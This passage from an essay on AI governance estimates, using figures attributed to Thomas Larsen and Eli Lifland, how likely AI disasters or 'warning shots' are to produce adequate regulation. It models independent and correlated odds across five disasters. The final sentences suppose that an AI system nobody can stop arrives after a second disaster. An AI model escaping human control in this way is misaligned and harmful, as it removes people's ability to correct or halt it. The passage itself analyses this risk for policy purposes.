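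Two people who replied to Soares in 2022 made such estimates, and they disagreed about where the main difficulty lies. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that it would shift effort towards safety and a 70% chance that this shift would be enough, for an overall chance of under 6%. Eli Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75%, the chance of a good plan for responding to it at 50%, and the chance of enough influence to carry out the plan at 35%. But he gave the plan only a 5% chance of making the difference between doom and a flourishing future, so his overall chance was 0.66%.

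Both men wrote quickly and were estimating slightly different things, so their totals are not directly comparable. Events since then have affected Larsen's estimate more. If the July break-in counts as a warning shot, his first step has already happened, and his other two numbers would put the total at 56%. That seems too high, since Congress had not passed a law on AI agents by early December.

There may also be more than one disaster. If five disasters each had an independent 10% chance of leading to adequate rules, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is the best arithmetical argument for expecting disasters to lead to adequate rules, but the chances would not be independent, because the same president, the same rivalry with China and the same industry could block the response each time.

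Suppose there is a 50% chance that politics makes adequate rules impossible, and that otherwise each disaster has a 20% chance of producing them. Each disaster still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the five produces adequate rules falls to about 34%. If the same obstacles decided every case the same way, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single disaster.

One disaster can also change the chance that the next one leads governments to stop dangerous AI. Suppose that chance starts at 10%. The chance that at least one of five disasters leads them to act is about 27% if it falls by two points each time as people get used to the incidents, and about 53% if it rises by two points each time as pressure builds. All of these figures assume that there is time for five disasters. If a system that nobody can stop arrives after the second, independent chances of 10%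 give a total of only 19%.
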